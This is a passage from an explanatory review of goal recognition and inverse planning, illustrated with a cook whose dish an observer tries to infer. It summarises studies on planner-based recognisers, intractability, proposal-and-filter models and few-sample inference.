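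With a planner, the observer can add "soup and tea" to the candidates as a single goal. Suppose the prior is 0.24 for soup alone, 0.14 for tea alone and 0.06 for both, and the observer considers no other goals. The cook fills the kettle and chops a carrot. If including these actions adds two steps to a plan for either item alone, but leaving them out adds two steps to a plan for both, the likelihood is 0.12 for soup alone, 0.12 for tea alone and 0.88 for both. The posterior probability is about 54 percent for both, 29 percent for soup alone and 17 percent for tea alone.

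Ramírez and Geffner regard handling such joint goals as a particular strength of planning, because a plan for two goals may not just combine the plans for each. The cook could boil one kettle for both the soup and the tea, which takes fewer steps than boiling water twice. If both recipes needed the only clean pan, the joint plan would take more steps than the two separate plans together. A library that stores each recipe separately doesn't record these interactions.

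The disadvantage is the number of combinations. Ten dishes make 45 possible pairs, or 1,023 possible menus if the cook could be making any number of them.

### Subgoals and menus

People usually describe cooking in terms of subgoals, such as preparing the vegetables or making dessert, rather than single actions. Some subgoals are landmarks, meaning nobody can reach the goal without them. An observer who knows that nobody can boil pasta without hot water can infer that heating the water is a subgoal without having watched this cook before. Other subgoals are the person's own choice. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's third maze experiment, for example, an alien kept visiting one square that it didn't need to pass through to reach its destination, so people had to learn about this subgoal from the alien's behaviour.

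*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combines a hierarchy of tasks with planning and probability. It models observed actions, such as a cook's, as arising in three stages. The cook first divides the goal into smaller tasks, and is more likely to choose a way that takes less effort. The cook then carries out the resulting steps, choosing at random among those that are ready. If the carrots need peeling and the pot needs filling, either could come first. Finally, the observer sees the actions up to some point, possibly with gaps. The probability of a particular plan and set of observations together is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

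Adding up these products for every possible plan would take too long. Zhang and colleagues instead use a planner to find one good plan that fits the observations and another that need not fit them, then divide the probability of the first by that of the second. A goal scores well if the observed actions are close to what someone with that goal would have done.

An earlier recogniser by Höller and colleagues picks the goal with the shortest plan that fits the observations. Suppose pasta takes six steps with sauce from a jar and eight with carrot sauce, while carrot soup takes nine. When the cook peels a carrot, the earlier recogniser picks pasta, because the carrot sauce plan is one step shorter than the soup plan. Zhang and colleagues' method favours soup, because peeling a carrot makes the pasta plan two steps longer than necessary but adds nothing to the shortest soup plan.

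Their method still gives some preference to short plans, because it assumes that the observer doesn't know how far the cook has got and treats every stopping point as equally likely. A ten-step plan has 11 stopping points, counting the one before the cook starts, and a twenty-step plan has 21. If the observer has seen the first four steps and they fit both plans perfectly, the shorter plan is nearly twice as likely. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the human preference for shorter solutions in the Sokoban experiment. But the argument applies to an observer who walks in at a random moment. Someone who has watched from the start knows that the cook has taken exactly four steps, so they have no such reason to favour the shorter plan.

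Zhang and colleagues tested the method on menus chosen from 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts, which gave more than 1,000 possible goals. The table shows how often each method included the true menu in its answer:

| Share of the cook's actions seen | Earlier recogniser, one guess | New method, one guess | New method, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
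| First 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| First 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| First 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

The large improvements come from allowing three guesses, which the earlier recogniser can't produce. A list of three menus would be useful to a friend deciding which ingredients to get out, but not to one who has to start cooking a particular dish. With one guess each, the new method is better early on and worse later. Its disadvantage grew when Zhang and colleagues randomly removed a fifth of the actions. With one guess after 80 percent of the plan, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the earlier recogniser.

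To save time, the new method chose at most five menus in each problem by looking for short plans that fit the observations, and calculated probabilities only for those. After the first 20 percent of the actions, the true menu was among those menus only 22 percent of the time. In the other cases, the method could not have ranked the true menu first, however well it calculated the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also show that an action unrelated to the goal can cause the earlier recogniser to fail. It correctly identified a cook's goal as spaghetti carbonara, but when the researchers had the cook also add milk to a second pan, it inferred that the cook was making vanilla pudding as well. When the cook instead added spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. In theory, the new framework would treat the extra action as unlikely under carbonara and still give carbonara some probability.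 The researchers couldn't test this because they had no planner that allows for unrelated steps.

### Tests made by planners

The cooks in these menus were also computer programs that followed the lowest-cost plans. Zhang and colleagues point out that this favours recognisers that rely on plan costs, which may be why the new method fell behind once it had seen most of the actions.

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that the problem affects the whole field because nearly all recent methods have used the test problems that Ramírez and Geffner created or later versions of them. These typically don't test a recogniser on several different plans for the same goal, so a recogniser could do well because it suits the plans one kind of program tends to produce. In the kitchen, this would be like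 testing an observer only on cooks who fill the pot before they touch the vegetables.

Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal and tested the landmark method on all of them. In one example, someone was stacking blocks to spell "draw", and the other candidates were "raw", "row" and "ear". After the researchers randomly removed half the actions from each plan, the method identified the word in only one case out of five.

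They also measured how often the goals the method selected were correct. With half the actions visible, the figure was 91 percent when they counted every correct answer, but 54 percent when they counted one only if the method had recognised the same goal from all five plans. With a tenth of the actions visible, the stricter count lowered the figure from 81 percent to 13 percent. Their measure of accuracy fell much less, to 76 percent at worst, but it also counts each wrong goal the method rejects as a correct answer. With 20 candidates, a recogniser that selects a single wrong goal would still score 90 percent on that measure.

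These results are good evidence that one success doesn't show that a recogniser can handle a goal reliably, but weaker evidence of planner bias. Being right five times out of five is harder than being right once, whatever program made the plans. A recogniser with an independent 80 percent chance of success each time would get all five right only about a third of the time. Each plan also lost a different random set of actions, so some failures may have come from which steps were missing rather than the order in which the cook did them. When Abdelwahed and colleagues removed nothing, requiring all five successes lowered the figure only from 95 to 93 percent, but that doesn't settle the question because a complete plan always includes every landmark. A clearer test would compare plans from different programs, or from people, while hiding the same steps in each.

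The test problems in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) include sequences that stop early and sequences with actions missing at random. In a kitchen, most gaps aren't random. An observer who is on the phone misses several steps in a row, and one who can't see the fridge misses every trip to it. If the missing steps are the ones that distinguish soup from pasta, an observer can see most of the cook's actions and still not know which dish the cook is making.

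All of these methods also depend on someone having described the kitchen correctly. Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions have predictable effects, and that both the cook and the observer know the exact starting state. If the stove is broken and the description omits this, the planner will calculate the wrong costs. It will also get them wrong if the description assumes the cook knows about the stove when the cook doesn't. Gusmão and colleagues assume that every observed action is accurate, so their method doesn't allow for an observer who mistakes the sugar for the salt. And although a planner can find a new way to make soup, it can't infer that the cook is boiling carrots to dye a tablecloth unless someone has listed that as a possible goal.

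## Why people cannot check every possible goal

A complete list of possible goals would include things like dyeing a tablecloth, but it would be enormous even if it covered only food. Suppose a kitchen contains 20 ingredients and each dish uses between one and five of them. There are 20 ways to choose one ingredient, 190 ways to choose two, 1,140 to choose three, 4,845 to choose four and 15,504 to choose five. That makes 21,699 dishes, before considering quantities or methods. If the cook could boil, fry or bake each combination, or serve it raw, there would be 86,796. If a dish could use any number of ingredients, there would be more than a million combinations, and adding one more ingredient to the kitchen would roughly double them.

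Most of these dishes would be disgusting, so the number of goals a cook might really have is smaller than this count. But that helps an observer only if they can ignore the disgusting dishes without considering each one.

Tasks outside the kitchen can also have many possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in the Block Words task, nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words.

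### How goals combine

People also combine simple goals into more complicated ones. The table shows four ways to do this and how many two-part goals each produces from 20 simple ones.

| Combination | Example | Number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| And | Make soup and make tea | 190 |
| Or | Make coffee or make tea | 190 |
| Then | Bake bread, then make soup | 380 |
| Without | Make soup without using up the onions | 380 |

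"Then" and "without" produce twice as many goals because swapping the two parts gives a different goal. In total, there are 1,140 two-part goals. There are far more three-part goals, and the pattern "A or B, then C" alone produces 3,420.

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to desires built with "and", "or" and "then". In one of its examples, someone wants either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone. That person could get the tea, or the coffee and milk in either order, before getting the scone. The model assumes that people tend to choose the way that takes the least effort and then carry it out efficiently. Its prior gives higher probability to desires with shorter descriptions.

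In a test of the model, 33 people looked at 19 pictures of the routes an agent took between three places over one or two days. For each picture, they rated how strongly they believed the agent had each of three desires. Their ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.92. The correlation was 0.80 for a simpler model, which accepted any desire that the actions satisfied and preferred the shortest.

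The two models give different answers when, for example, the agent goes to place A and then to place C. This route satisfies both "A then C" and "A and C in any order". If the two orders take equal effort, someone with the second goal will go to C first half the time, so the route favours "A then C" by about two to one, or four to one if the agent repeats it the next day. Participants were more confident that the order mattered when they saw the same route on both days. In a kitchen, the observer would have to allow for the layout, since a cook who always gets the milk before the coffee may do so only because they pass the fridge first.

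The participants rated only desires that the model had ranked among the three most probable, so the experiment is good evidence that people can judge a combined goal, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves. The evidence for the full model over the simpler one is also modest, because the confidence interval for the difference between the correlations ran from 0.009 to 0.18.

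"Or" can describe either an observer's uncertainty or the goal itself. An observer who thinks "soup or stock" may only be unsure which one the cook has settled on. A cook whose goal is "coffee or tea" would be satisfied with either, and will make tea when the coffee runs out, whereas a cook who wants coffee may go to the shop.

Combined goals also take more work to test. If a cook can add a soup's six ingredients in any order, there are 720 orders to consider for that one soup.

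### Goals that people invent

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues suggest that people also use "not" when they think about desires, but they didn't test this. Negation does appear in the goals people make up for themselves. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual children's bedroom full of toys. One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

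An observer could easily miss the "without" part of such a goal, because the evidence for it is something the person doesn't do. A cook making soup without onions looks just like one who hasn't added them yet.

Davidson and colleagues translated 98 of the games by hand into short computer programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score, so it can represent partial success. For example, a program for the goal of a cook folding dumplings might add a point for each dumpling that stays shut and subtract one for each that bursts. Anyone can add another condition to a program, so there is no limit to the number of possible goals.

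The games shared many of their parts. The five most common structures accounted for 47.5 percent of all the structures in the programs, counting repeats. But half of the 126 different structures appeared only once, and these made up about 12 percent of the total. By a standard statistical estimate, the next structure someone used would also have about a 12 percent chance of being new. An observer with a list of every structure these 98 people used would therefore still soon meet one that wasn't on it.

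There were also many possible goals that nobody chose. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, but none proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. Davidson and colleagues wrote a program that generated new games, and asked 100 people to rate some of them alongside participants' games. Raters found a generated game about as human-like as a participant's game when the two had the same general make-up. They found games with an unfamiliar make-up less human-like and harder to understand. Some of these combined parts that made sense separately but didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks. It is evidently much easier to generate combinations than to know which ones a person might want.

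The researchers left out several games that were unclear or too complex, so the collection is probably clearer and simpler than people's goals in general. They also say that it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program. Goals that a person can achieve in an evening should be easier, though it isn't obvious how to write "make something nice for dinner" as a program either.

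### The cost of checking every goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how the work of exact inverse planning grows:

cost ∝ G × B × T

An observer who checks every candidate goal has to search for each one at each observed step, and the planning budget limits each of those searches. The largest set of words in the experiment had 807 members. With a budget of 100 and ten observed steps, checking all of them would take 807 × 100 × 10 = 807,000 units of search. Checking all 21,699 dishes would take about 21.7 million.

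A computer can handle 807,000 units, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran the exact calculation to compare it with people's guesses. At ten units a second, a person would need more than 22 hours. This comparison is rough, because brains do much of their work in parallel and nobody knows how long one unit would take them. But a friend in the doorway often has an idea of what the cook is making within seconds, probably without having considered every dish.

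These figures also assume a small budget. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) did not need one in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, because each attempt in their game is a single shot of a ball. With 100 levels of power and 360 angles, there are 36,000 possible shots, so they could calculate what every shot would score under every goal. Participants invented goals for the game and recorded several attempts at each. A program then used the attempts to pick the goal from a list of two to eight, and did better than chance at every list length.

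If the game had allowed two shots in a row, there would have been about 1.3 billion combinations to score, and an everyday task like making soup takes far more than two decisions. Davidson and colleagues left the open-ended version of the problem, in which there is no list of goals, for future research.

### What makes inference intractable

Under the formula, doubling the number of goals doubles the work of exact inference. The number of goals can double each time the kitchen gains an ingredient, so the work can soon become unmanageable.

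Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013) studied this kind of growth mathematically in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*. They used Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's inverse planning model, written as a Bayesian network that connects goals, actions and states of the world. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) describe the model and the results in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*.

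In general, finding the most probable goals in such a network is *intractable*, which means that the time it takes grows exponentially, or faster, as the problem gets bigger. Zeppi and Blokpoel compare two imaginary methods for a problem of size n, one taking time in proportion to n² and the other in proportion to 2ⁿ:

| Size of problem (n) | Time if it grows as n² | Time if it grows as 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
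| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | about 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

A faster brain or computer would hardly help. With the exponential method, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle a problem only about ten units larger in the same time.

Problems like this are called *NP-hard*. A method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem quickly would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

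Blokpoel and colleagues then asked whether inference becomes fast if some feature of the problem stays small. They looked at five features:

- how many actions the observer sees
- how many actions are available to the person at each point
- how many goals the person has at once
- how many possibilities there are for each of those goals
- how far the most probable explanation is from being certain

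Inference is tractable if a person has few goals at once and few possibilities for each. A cook who is making a starter, a main course and a drink, with ten possibilities for each, could have any of 1,000 menus in mind. Ten courses with ten possibilities each would allow ten billion menus, and three courses with 1,000 possibilities each would allow a billion. Seeing only a few actions is not known to guarantee fast inference, so an observer can't count on a short glimpse being easier to interpret than a long one.

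Everyday cooking seems to meet the first condition, since most people make only one or two things at a time. Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that people who want to be understood quickly might also limit how many goals they pursue at once. The second condition is more doubtful. People in the same culture may share nearly all their possible goals, but the shared set can still be huge, and Zeppi and Blokpoel don't identify any known cultural mechanism that would keep it small.

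A family that rotates through a dozen dinners probably meets both conditions. A guest in a stranger's kitchen doesn't start with such a short list, but can also often guess quickly that the cook is making soup. Either the guest has some other way of shortening the list, or people don't do exact inference.

Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) take a similar approach to communication. They treat conditions that make inference tractable as candidate explanations of how people understand one another so quickly. Researchers still have to show that these conditions hold in daily life, and it would be useful to know whether people slow down or make more mistakes when the conditions don't hold.

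### Rough answers can also be hard to find

Even if people need only a roughly correct answer, approximating a Bayesian inference can itself be intractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that giving up exactness doesn't necessarily make a problem tractable, and that a fast method can sometimes be accurate.

If only one of the million or so combinations of ingredients explains what the cook has done, an observer who tests them at random will go through about half a million, on average, before finding it. Until then, the observer won't have even a nearly correct answer, because nothing else they have tested fits.

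Such results apply to methods that guarantee a good approximation in every case. A method that does well in ordinary kitchens and badly in strange ones can still be fast, but only if it exploits something about ordinary kitchens.

### Ways round the problem

Intractability results describe the worst cases, which may be rare. Cooks seldom choose actions that fit thousands of dishes equally well, and one distinctive step often rules out most of the alternatives. This argument is reasonable but incomplete without an account of what makes ordinary cases easier, which Blokpoel and colleagues were looking for. Also, an observer who checks every dish on a list of 21,699 takes just as long when the answer is obvious.

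Context could instead shorten the list of possible goals before inference begins. At eight in the morning, the observer might consider only breakfasts. Zeppi and Blokpoel discuss a broader version of this idea by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, who argues that people make each other easier to understand through imitation, teaching and shared norms. He calls this *mindshaping*. If everyone learns to make breakfast in much the same way, an observer has fewer possibilities to consider. Zeppi and Blokpoel agree that this could help, but only certain combinations of restrictions make inference tractable, so a general claim that people are alike isn't enough.

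Another difficulty with relying on context is that almost any fact might be relevant. The cook may have been to the dentist and want soft food, or may have borrowed a Georgian cookbook last week. If the observer has to compare every dish with every such fact, shortening the list takes as much work as the inference it was supposed to replace. The time of day saves effort only if it makes the observer think of toast directly, without first ruling out all the dishes that people don't eat for breakfast. A shortened list may also leave out the right answer, as when somebody starts the evening's stew at eight in the morning.

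Observers can also settle for inferring a vaguer goal, such as "making something hot", as the readers in Blaylock's account did when they lacked details. A vague goal is always at least as probable as any specific goal it includes, and it may be all the observer needs. A friend who knows only that the cook is making something hot can still clear a space for the pan, but won't know whether to buy noodles.

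Considering a vague goal like "something hot" saves work only if the observer knows something about hot food in general, such as that people usually turn on the stove to make it. Without that knowledge, the observer would have to consider every hot dish and average the results to calculate exactly how likely the cook's actions are given that goal.

### Goals that never come to mind

*How We Know What Not to Think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) discusses a similar problem. A person deciding what to do could do almost anything, but considers only a few possible actions. The paper argues that the actions people consider by default tend to be both likely and generally valuable. Someone with a bag of carrots might think of making soup or a salad, but juggling the carrots doesn't occur to them, so they don't have to reject it.

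This account is mainly about possible actions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a parallel with how observers come up with possible goals for other people. If an observer and a cook tend to think of the same dishes, the few that occur to the observer will often include the one the cook chose. The observer wouldn't have to reject the other 21,000 or so, or even know that they were possible.

The same tendency would make unusual goals hard to guess, even when they fully explain the actions. A friend who sees a pot of onion skins simmering will probably think of stock, and may not think of dye until the cook puts a tablecloth in.

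## How a few plausible goals are proposed and then filtered

A friend who sees onion skins simmering thinks of stock because onions and simmering water usually go together in stock. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their 2024 model of goal inference around associations like this. In the model, the observer thinks of a few complete goals based on what the person has done so far, then uses inverse planning to check whether someone with each goal would have acted this way. The observer drops goals that fail the check and thinks of new ones as the person continues. The amount of work therefore depends on how many goals come to mind, not on how many are possible.

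### Completing a subgoal

In the model, the observer knows which subgoals tend to go together. If the cook boils a kettle, the observer thinks of something that often accompanies boiling water, such as putting a tea bag in a mug, and combines the two into the goal of making tea. This quick suggestion is a *proposal*. An observer who has learned the associations can retrieve a proposal in about the same time however many goals exist, without searching through them all.

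Proposals can easily be wrong, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person stacking lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom. The person puts i on top of n and k, which brings "pink" to mind. Then the person puts t on top of p. An observer who relied only on association would keep guessing "pink", because the tower still reads "ink" and a p would complete it. But someone spelling "pink" would now have to take the t off again, so the word no longer explains what the person did.

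### What the algorithm does at each step

The model extends SIPS, the particle filter that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2020, which chose among a fixed set of goals. The new version has no such set. It keeps up to N hypotheses, and each time the person acts, it goes through these steps:

1. Propose N new goals, using the latest action and the current state of the scene.
2. Simulate how someone with each new goal would have planned from the start.
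3. Give each new goal a weight, which depends on its prior, on how well it explains all the actions so far and on how likely the algorithm was to propose it.
4. Update the plans for the goals kept from earlier, and multiply the weight of each by the probability of the latest action.
5. Draw N hypotheses at random from the old and new goals together, with chances in proportion to their weights.
6. Merge any duplicates and add up their weights.

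After the last action, the algorithm returns a list of at most N goals with their weights.

Suppose the algorithm has kept "pink" and "think" with equal weights, and the t is on top of the h. Someone spelling "think" needs to move the t to reach the h, and could put it on the p or on the table equally well. Someone spelling "pink" would waste two steps by putting it on the p. If those are the only two places for the t and β is 1, putting it on the p has a probability of 0.5 under "think" and 0.12 under "pink". Reweighting after that move leaves "think" with 81 percent of the weight and "pink" with 19 percent. If the algorithm then drew two hypotheses from this pair with replacement, it would lose "pink" about 65 percent of the time.

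A new goal has to explain the earlier actions as well as the latest one, so the second step checks it against all the actions so far. An observer who first thinks of dye when the cook fetches a tablecloth still has to consider whether someone making dye would have peeled all those onions. The check takes longer as the actions add up, although the program saves time by reusing earlier calculations.

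### Allowing for what comes to mind easily

The weight of a new goal g is a fraction:

weight = P(g, plans, states, actions) / Q(g | latest state and action)

The numerator is the prior probability of the goal multiplied by the probability that someone with that goal would plan and act as observed. The denominator, Q, is the probability that the algorithm would propose this goal after the latest action.

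Without the division, a goal would seem more likely just because it was easy to think of. Suppose the cook boils a kettle, and tea and coffee are equally probable once the observer has considered everything, so the top of the fraction is 0.2 for each. But boiling water makes the observer think of tea 80 percent of the time and coffee only 20 percent. Out of ten proposals, about eight will be tea. If every proposal had a weight of 0.2, tea would total 1.6 and coffee 0.4, and the observer would wrongly conclude that tea was four times as likely. Dividing by Q gives each tea proposal a weight of 0.25 and each coffee proposal a weight of 1. Eight tea proposals and two coffee proposals then both total 2, so the observer correctly concludes that the two drinks are equally likely.

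The division can correct only for goals that the observer has proposed. In this example, an observer who makes two proposals has a 64 percent chance of thinking of tea both times, in which case coffee gets no weight. With few samples, the model's guesses therefore lean towards goals that come to mind easily, though this effect weakens as the number of samples grows.

### Guessing words without a list

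Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the model with an open version of Block Words. In earlier versions, observers got a list of 5 to 20 words. Here, they told participants only that the word was English and had three to eight letters, which left 145 to 807 possible words, depending on the scenario.

The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, who each saw 8 of the 16 scenarios. An animation showed the person moving blocks and paused at intervals. At each pause, participants could type as many guesses as they liked and remove earlier ones. The researchers gave each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n, then averaged the probabilities across participants.

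The researchers designed four groups of scenarios. In "bottom-up friendly" scenarios, the person stacks the letters more or less in order, so completing a partial word is a good strategy. In "irrational alternatives", an obvious completion, such as "pink", stops making sense. "Garden paths" begin with moves that suggest the wrong word. In "uncommon words", the answer is a word like "chump" or "banish", which people may not think of.

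Participants who included the correct word among n guesses earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by n, which favored short lists. For example, if a participant thought one word had a 60 percent chance of being correct and another had a 30 percent chance, listing only the first would earn 6 cents on average, while listing both would earn 4.5 cents. Anyone who wanted the largest bonus would always enter just one word, so the number of guesses people typed isn't a reliable measure of how many they had in mind.

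The researchers left out 175 of the 800 sets of responses. In 36, the participant never changed their guesses, and in 139, the participant added guesses but never removed any. The researchers took this as a failure to follow the instructions, which is probably right in most cases. But the model is about people dropping goals that stop making sense, and the researchers excluded more than a fifth of the responses because the participants never dropped a guess.

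### How closely the model matched people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the overlap, or *intersection over union*, between the model's probabilities and the participants'. They took the smaller and the larger of the two probabilities for each word, then divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. Correlations would be misleading because both the model and the participants give nearly all of the possible words a probability of zero, and those zeros would count as agreement.

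Suppose people guess soup 60 percent of the time and stock 40 percent, while a model assigns 50 percent each to soup and pasta. The smaller of the two values for each dish is 0.5 for soup and 0 for stock and pasta, a total of 0.5. The larger values are 0.6 for soup, 0.4 for stock and 0.5 for pasta, a total of 1.5. The overlap is the first total divided by the second, or about 0.33. This score ranges from 0, when the guesses have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

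The full model's overlap with people's guesses was between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of samples. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without filtering scored 0.30 to 0.32. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared them, the overlap was 0.44. Two sets of guesses with an overlap of 0.35 share about 52 percent of their probability, compared with 47 percent at 0.31 and 61 percent at 0.44. The full model matches people better than either alternative, but at 0.35, its lead over exact inference is less than half of the gap between it and the 0.44 overlap among people.

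Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining gap comes from word frequencies. They based the model's prior on how common words are in ordinary text, and the fit was poor until they made the differences between words much smaller. With their best setting, the usual method takes the fourth root of each frequency, so a word that is 10,000 times as common becomes only 10 times as likely. People playing a word game evidently consider a wider range of words than they would expect to read. In a kitchen, a guest might likewise guess risotto more often than people make it.

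The comparison between the full model and proposals alone is more convincing because it held up with different ways of making proposals. This table shows the overlap with people when the algorithm used two samples:

| How the algorithm chooses a partial word to complete | Proposals alone | Proposals with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Any tower on the table | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| The tower the person just added to | 0.30 | 0.35 |
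| A tower that could use a block the person is uncovering | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| The tower just added to, or else one that could use an uncovered block | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Filtering brought the algorithm's inferences closer to people's in every row. It mattered most in the scenarios with irrational alternatives, where people and the full model were both considerably more accurate than proposals alone. In one of these, the person put m on top of f at the tenth step. People recognised that this made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". Both models that use inverse planning also gave those two words lower probabilities than "take", but proposals alone did not. This is good evidence that people do more than complete the letters in front of them.

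The evidence that people use very few samples is weaker. Two samples gave the best overlap, 0.354, but fifty did nearly as well, at 0.341. The two-sample model also best matched how much participants' answers varied. But people might give different answers because they know different words or pay different amounts of attention, even if each considers a dozen possibilities. The researchers also chose the number of samples, the proposal method and several other settings to fit these same participants, so the exact number of samples needs testing on new participants.

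### Garden paths and missing words

In research on reading, a "garden path" sentence is one whose opening leads readers to expect the wrong structure. Actions can mislead observers in a similar way. If a cook takes milk, eggs and butter out of the fridge just to reach the carrots at the back, an observer might think the cook is making pancakes.

In one Block Words garden path, the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom". Participants still strongly favoured these words at the eighth step, and so did the full model with two samples. The algorithm that used only proposals did not, because it starts afresh after every move. With more samples, the full model mostly avoided getting stuck, because it proposes a batch of new words at every step and soon includes the right one.

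People kept wrong guesses longer than the model did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people don't look for new goals after every action, and may do so only when they judge it worthwhile. That would save effort while a guess is working, and it would fit the older experiments in which readers kept one hypothesis until a later action ruled it out. The design of the task might also have contributed, because a wrong guess stayed on the screen until the participant clicked to remove it. A participant who had stopped believing in "custom" might have left it there. The bonus gave people an incentive to remove it, but the incentive was only a few cents.

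People can also fail to think of uncommon words. In one scenario, the answer was "chump", but the first moves also fit "jump" and "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth step, even though its prior was low. Most people didn't think of it until the twelfth and last step, and the two-sample model didn't propose it until then either. A low prior can't explain the delay, because exact inference used a low prior too. The people who missed "chump" probably hadn't thought of it at all, rather than considering it and judging it unlikely.

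### When checking is worth the effort

A *resource-rational* account explains behaviour as a sensible use of limited time and effort. Checking a goal takes work, so an observer could do better overall by checking fewer goals and accepting some mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the methods by subtracting a penalty for each sample from the expected reward for guessing correctly. Exact inference scored lower than the full model because it tracks hundreds of words. Proposing goals without checking them scored higher when the penalty was large enough, but checking was worthwhile across a wide range of penalties.

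Exact inference took 7.3 seconds per action on a laptop, compared with 0.08 seconds for the full model with two samples and 0.0004 seconds for proposals alone. On average, the three methods gave the correct word a probability of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.15, respectively. An approximation can do better than exact inference here because exact inference is only the best method on average if the words and moves follow its assumptions, and the researchers had picked these words and moves by hand. Many single runs of the two-sample model were also much better or worse than its average.

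*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general argument for using few samples. It starts with people's guesses about the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median guess was close to the best Bayesian answer, but individual guesses were spread out much as real baking times are. If everyone had calculated the best answer, the guesses should have clustered around it. It looks more as if each person thought of one or two cakes and answered accordingly.

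To see how much accuracy this loses, suppose the cook is making one of two dishes, and the more likely dish has a probability of p. An observer who knows this picks that dish and is right with probability p. An observer who draws one dish at random from the posterior, and goes with it, is right with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.7, the first observer is right 70 percent of the time and the second 58 percent. Vul and colleagues average over all values of p from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. An observer who guesses at random is then right 50 percent of the time, one who uses a single sample 67 percent, one who uses three samples 70 percent, and one who knows the full posterior 75 percent. A single sample therefore gives two thirds of the possible improvement over random guessing.

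Drawing more samples also takes time. Suppose a helper needs one second to imagine a dish the cook might be making and five seconds to fetch an ingredient. The helper gains a point for each right ingredient and loses a point for each wrong one. In four minutes, a helper who imagines one dish before each fetch can fetch 40 ingredients and should score about 13 points. A helper who imagines three can fetch only 30 and should score 12. Vul and colleagues found that drawing one sample is the best policy in this kind of game if acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

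The argument assumes that people make many decisions in a row and that mistakes do little harm. A friend who makes one trip to the shop gains little from deciding quickly, and someone about to add peanuts to a stranger's dinner should think for longer. Vul and colleagues also assume that people can draw samples from the correct posterior. This is a bigger assumption for goals than for baking times, because a person who has baked can remember a baking time, but an observer has to come up with a goal that fits this cook's actions. Observers might do this by proposing goals and filtering them, though two samples drawn this way will be less accurate than two from the true posterior.

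In 2008, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued instead that the cake predictions look optimal because researchers average over many people. In their simple model, each person draws on only a few remembered cases. Vul and colleagues quote them as saying that an account with two samples per person is "qualitatively distinct" from a Bayesian one. The dispute is partly over what to call Bayesian, since both sides think individuals rely on very few cases. For goal inference, it matters more whether people check the cases that come to mind. In the cake task, remembering a cake that baked for more than 45 minutes may be enough. In Block Words, people also checked their guesses, dropping those that still fitted the letters but no longer fitted the person's moves.

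### Recognition without a planner

An observer could also learn to recognise a goal directly from what they see. Someone who has watched a thousand people make risotto may recognise it without working out what a cook who wanted risotto would do. Computer programs can learn similarly from labelled videos. *EPFL-Smart-Kitchen-30* (2025), a collection of cooking videos, includes a test in which a program sees a clip and chooses one of four answers to the question "What recipe am I cooking?" The clip doesn't have to show the finished food.

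Learned recognition is fast after training, but it relies on new kitchens being like those in the training data. In these videos, people who cooked risotto also made an avocado salad, while those who cooked an omelette made a tomato salad. A program could therefore learn to infer risotto from avocado, which would work well in the test but badly almost everywhere else.

The proposals in Block Words are a simple kind of learned recognition, and they failed when an obvious completion stopped making sense. That counts against recognition based on a few neighbouring letters, but a program that learned from many more examples, including ones in which somebody puts a t on a p, might still come to reject "pink" without running a planner. Like a plan library, though, such a program would have trouble in a kitchen with a broken stove if all its examples came from kitchens with working stoves.

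### Guessing from a single scene

Sometimes the observer hasn't seen any actions. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how people infer a goal from a single picture. An observer who walks in and finds the cook standing at the fridge has to imagine both how the cook got there and where the cook will go next.

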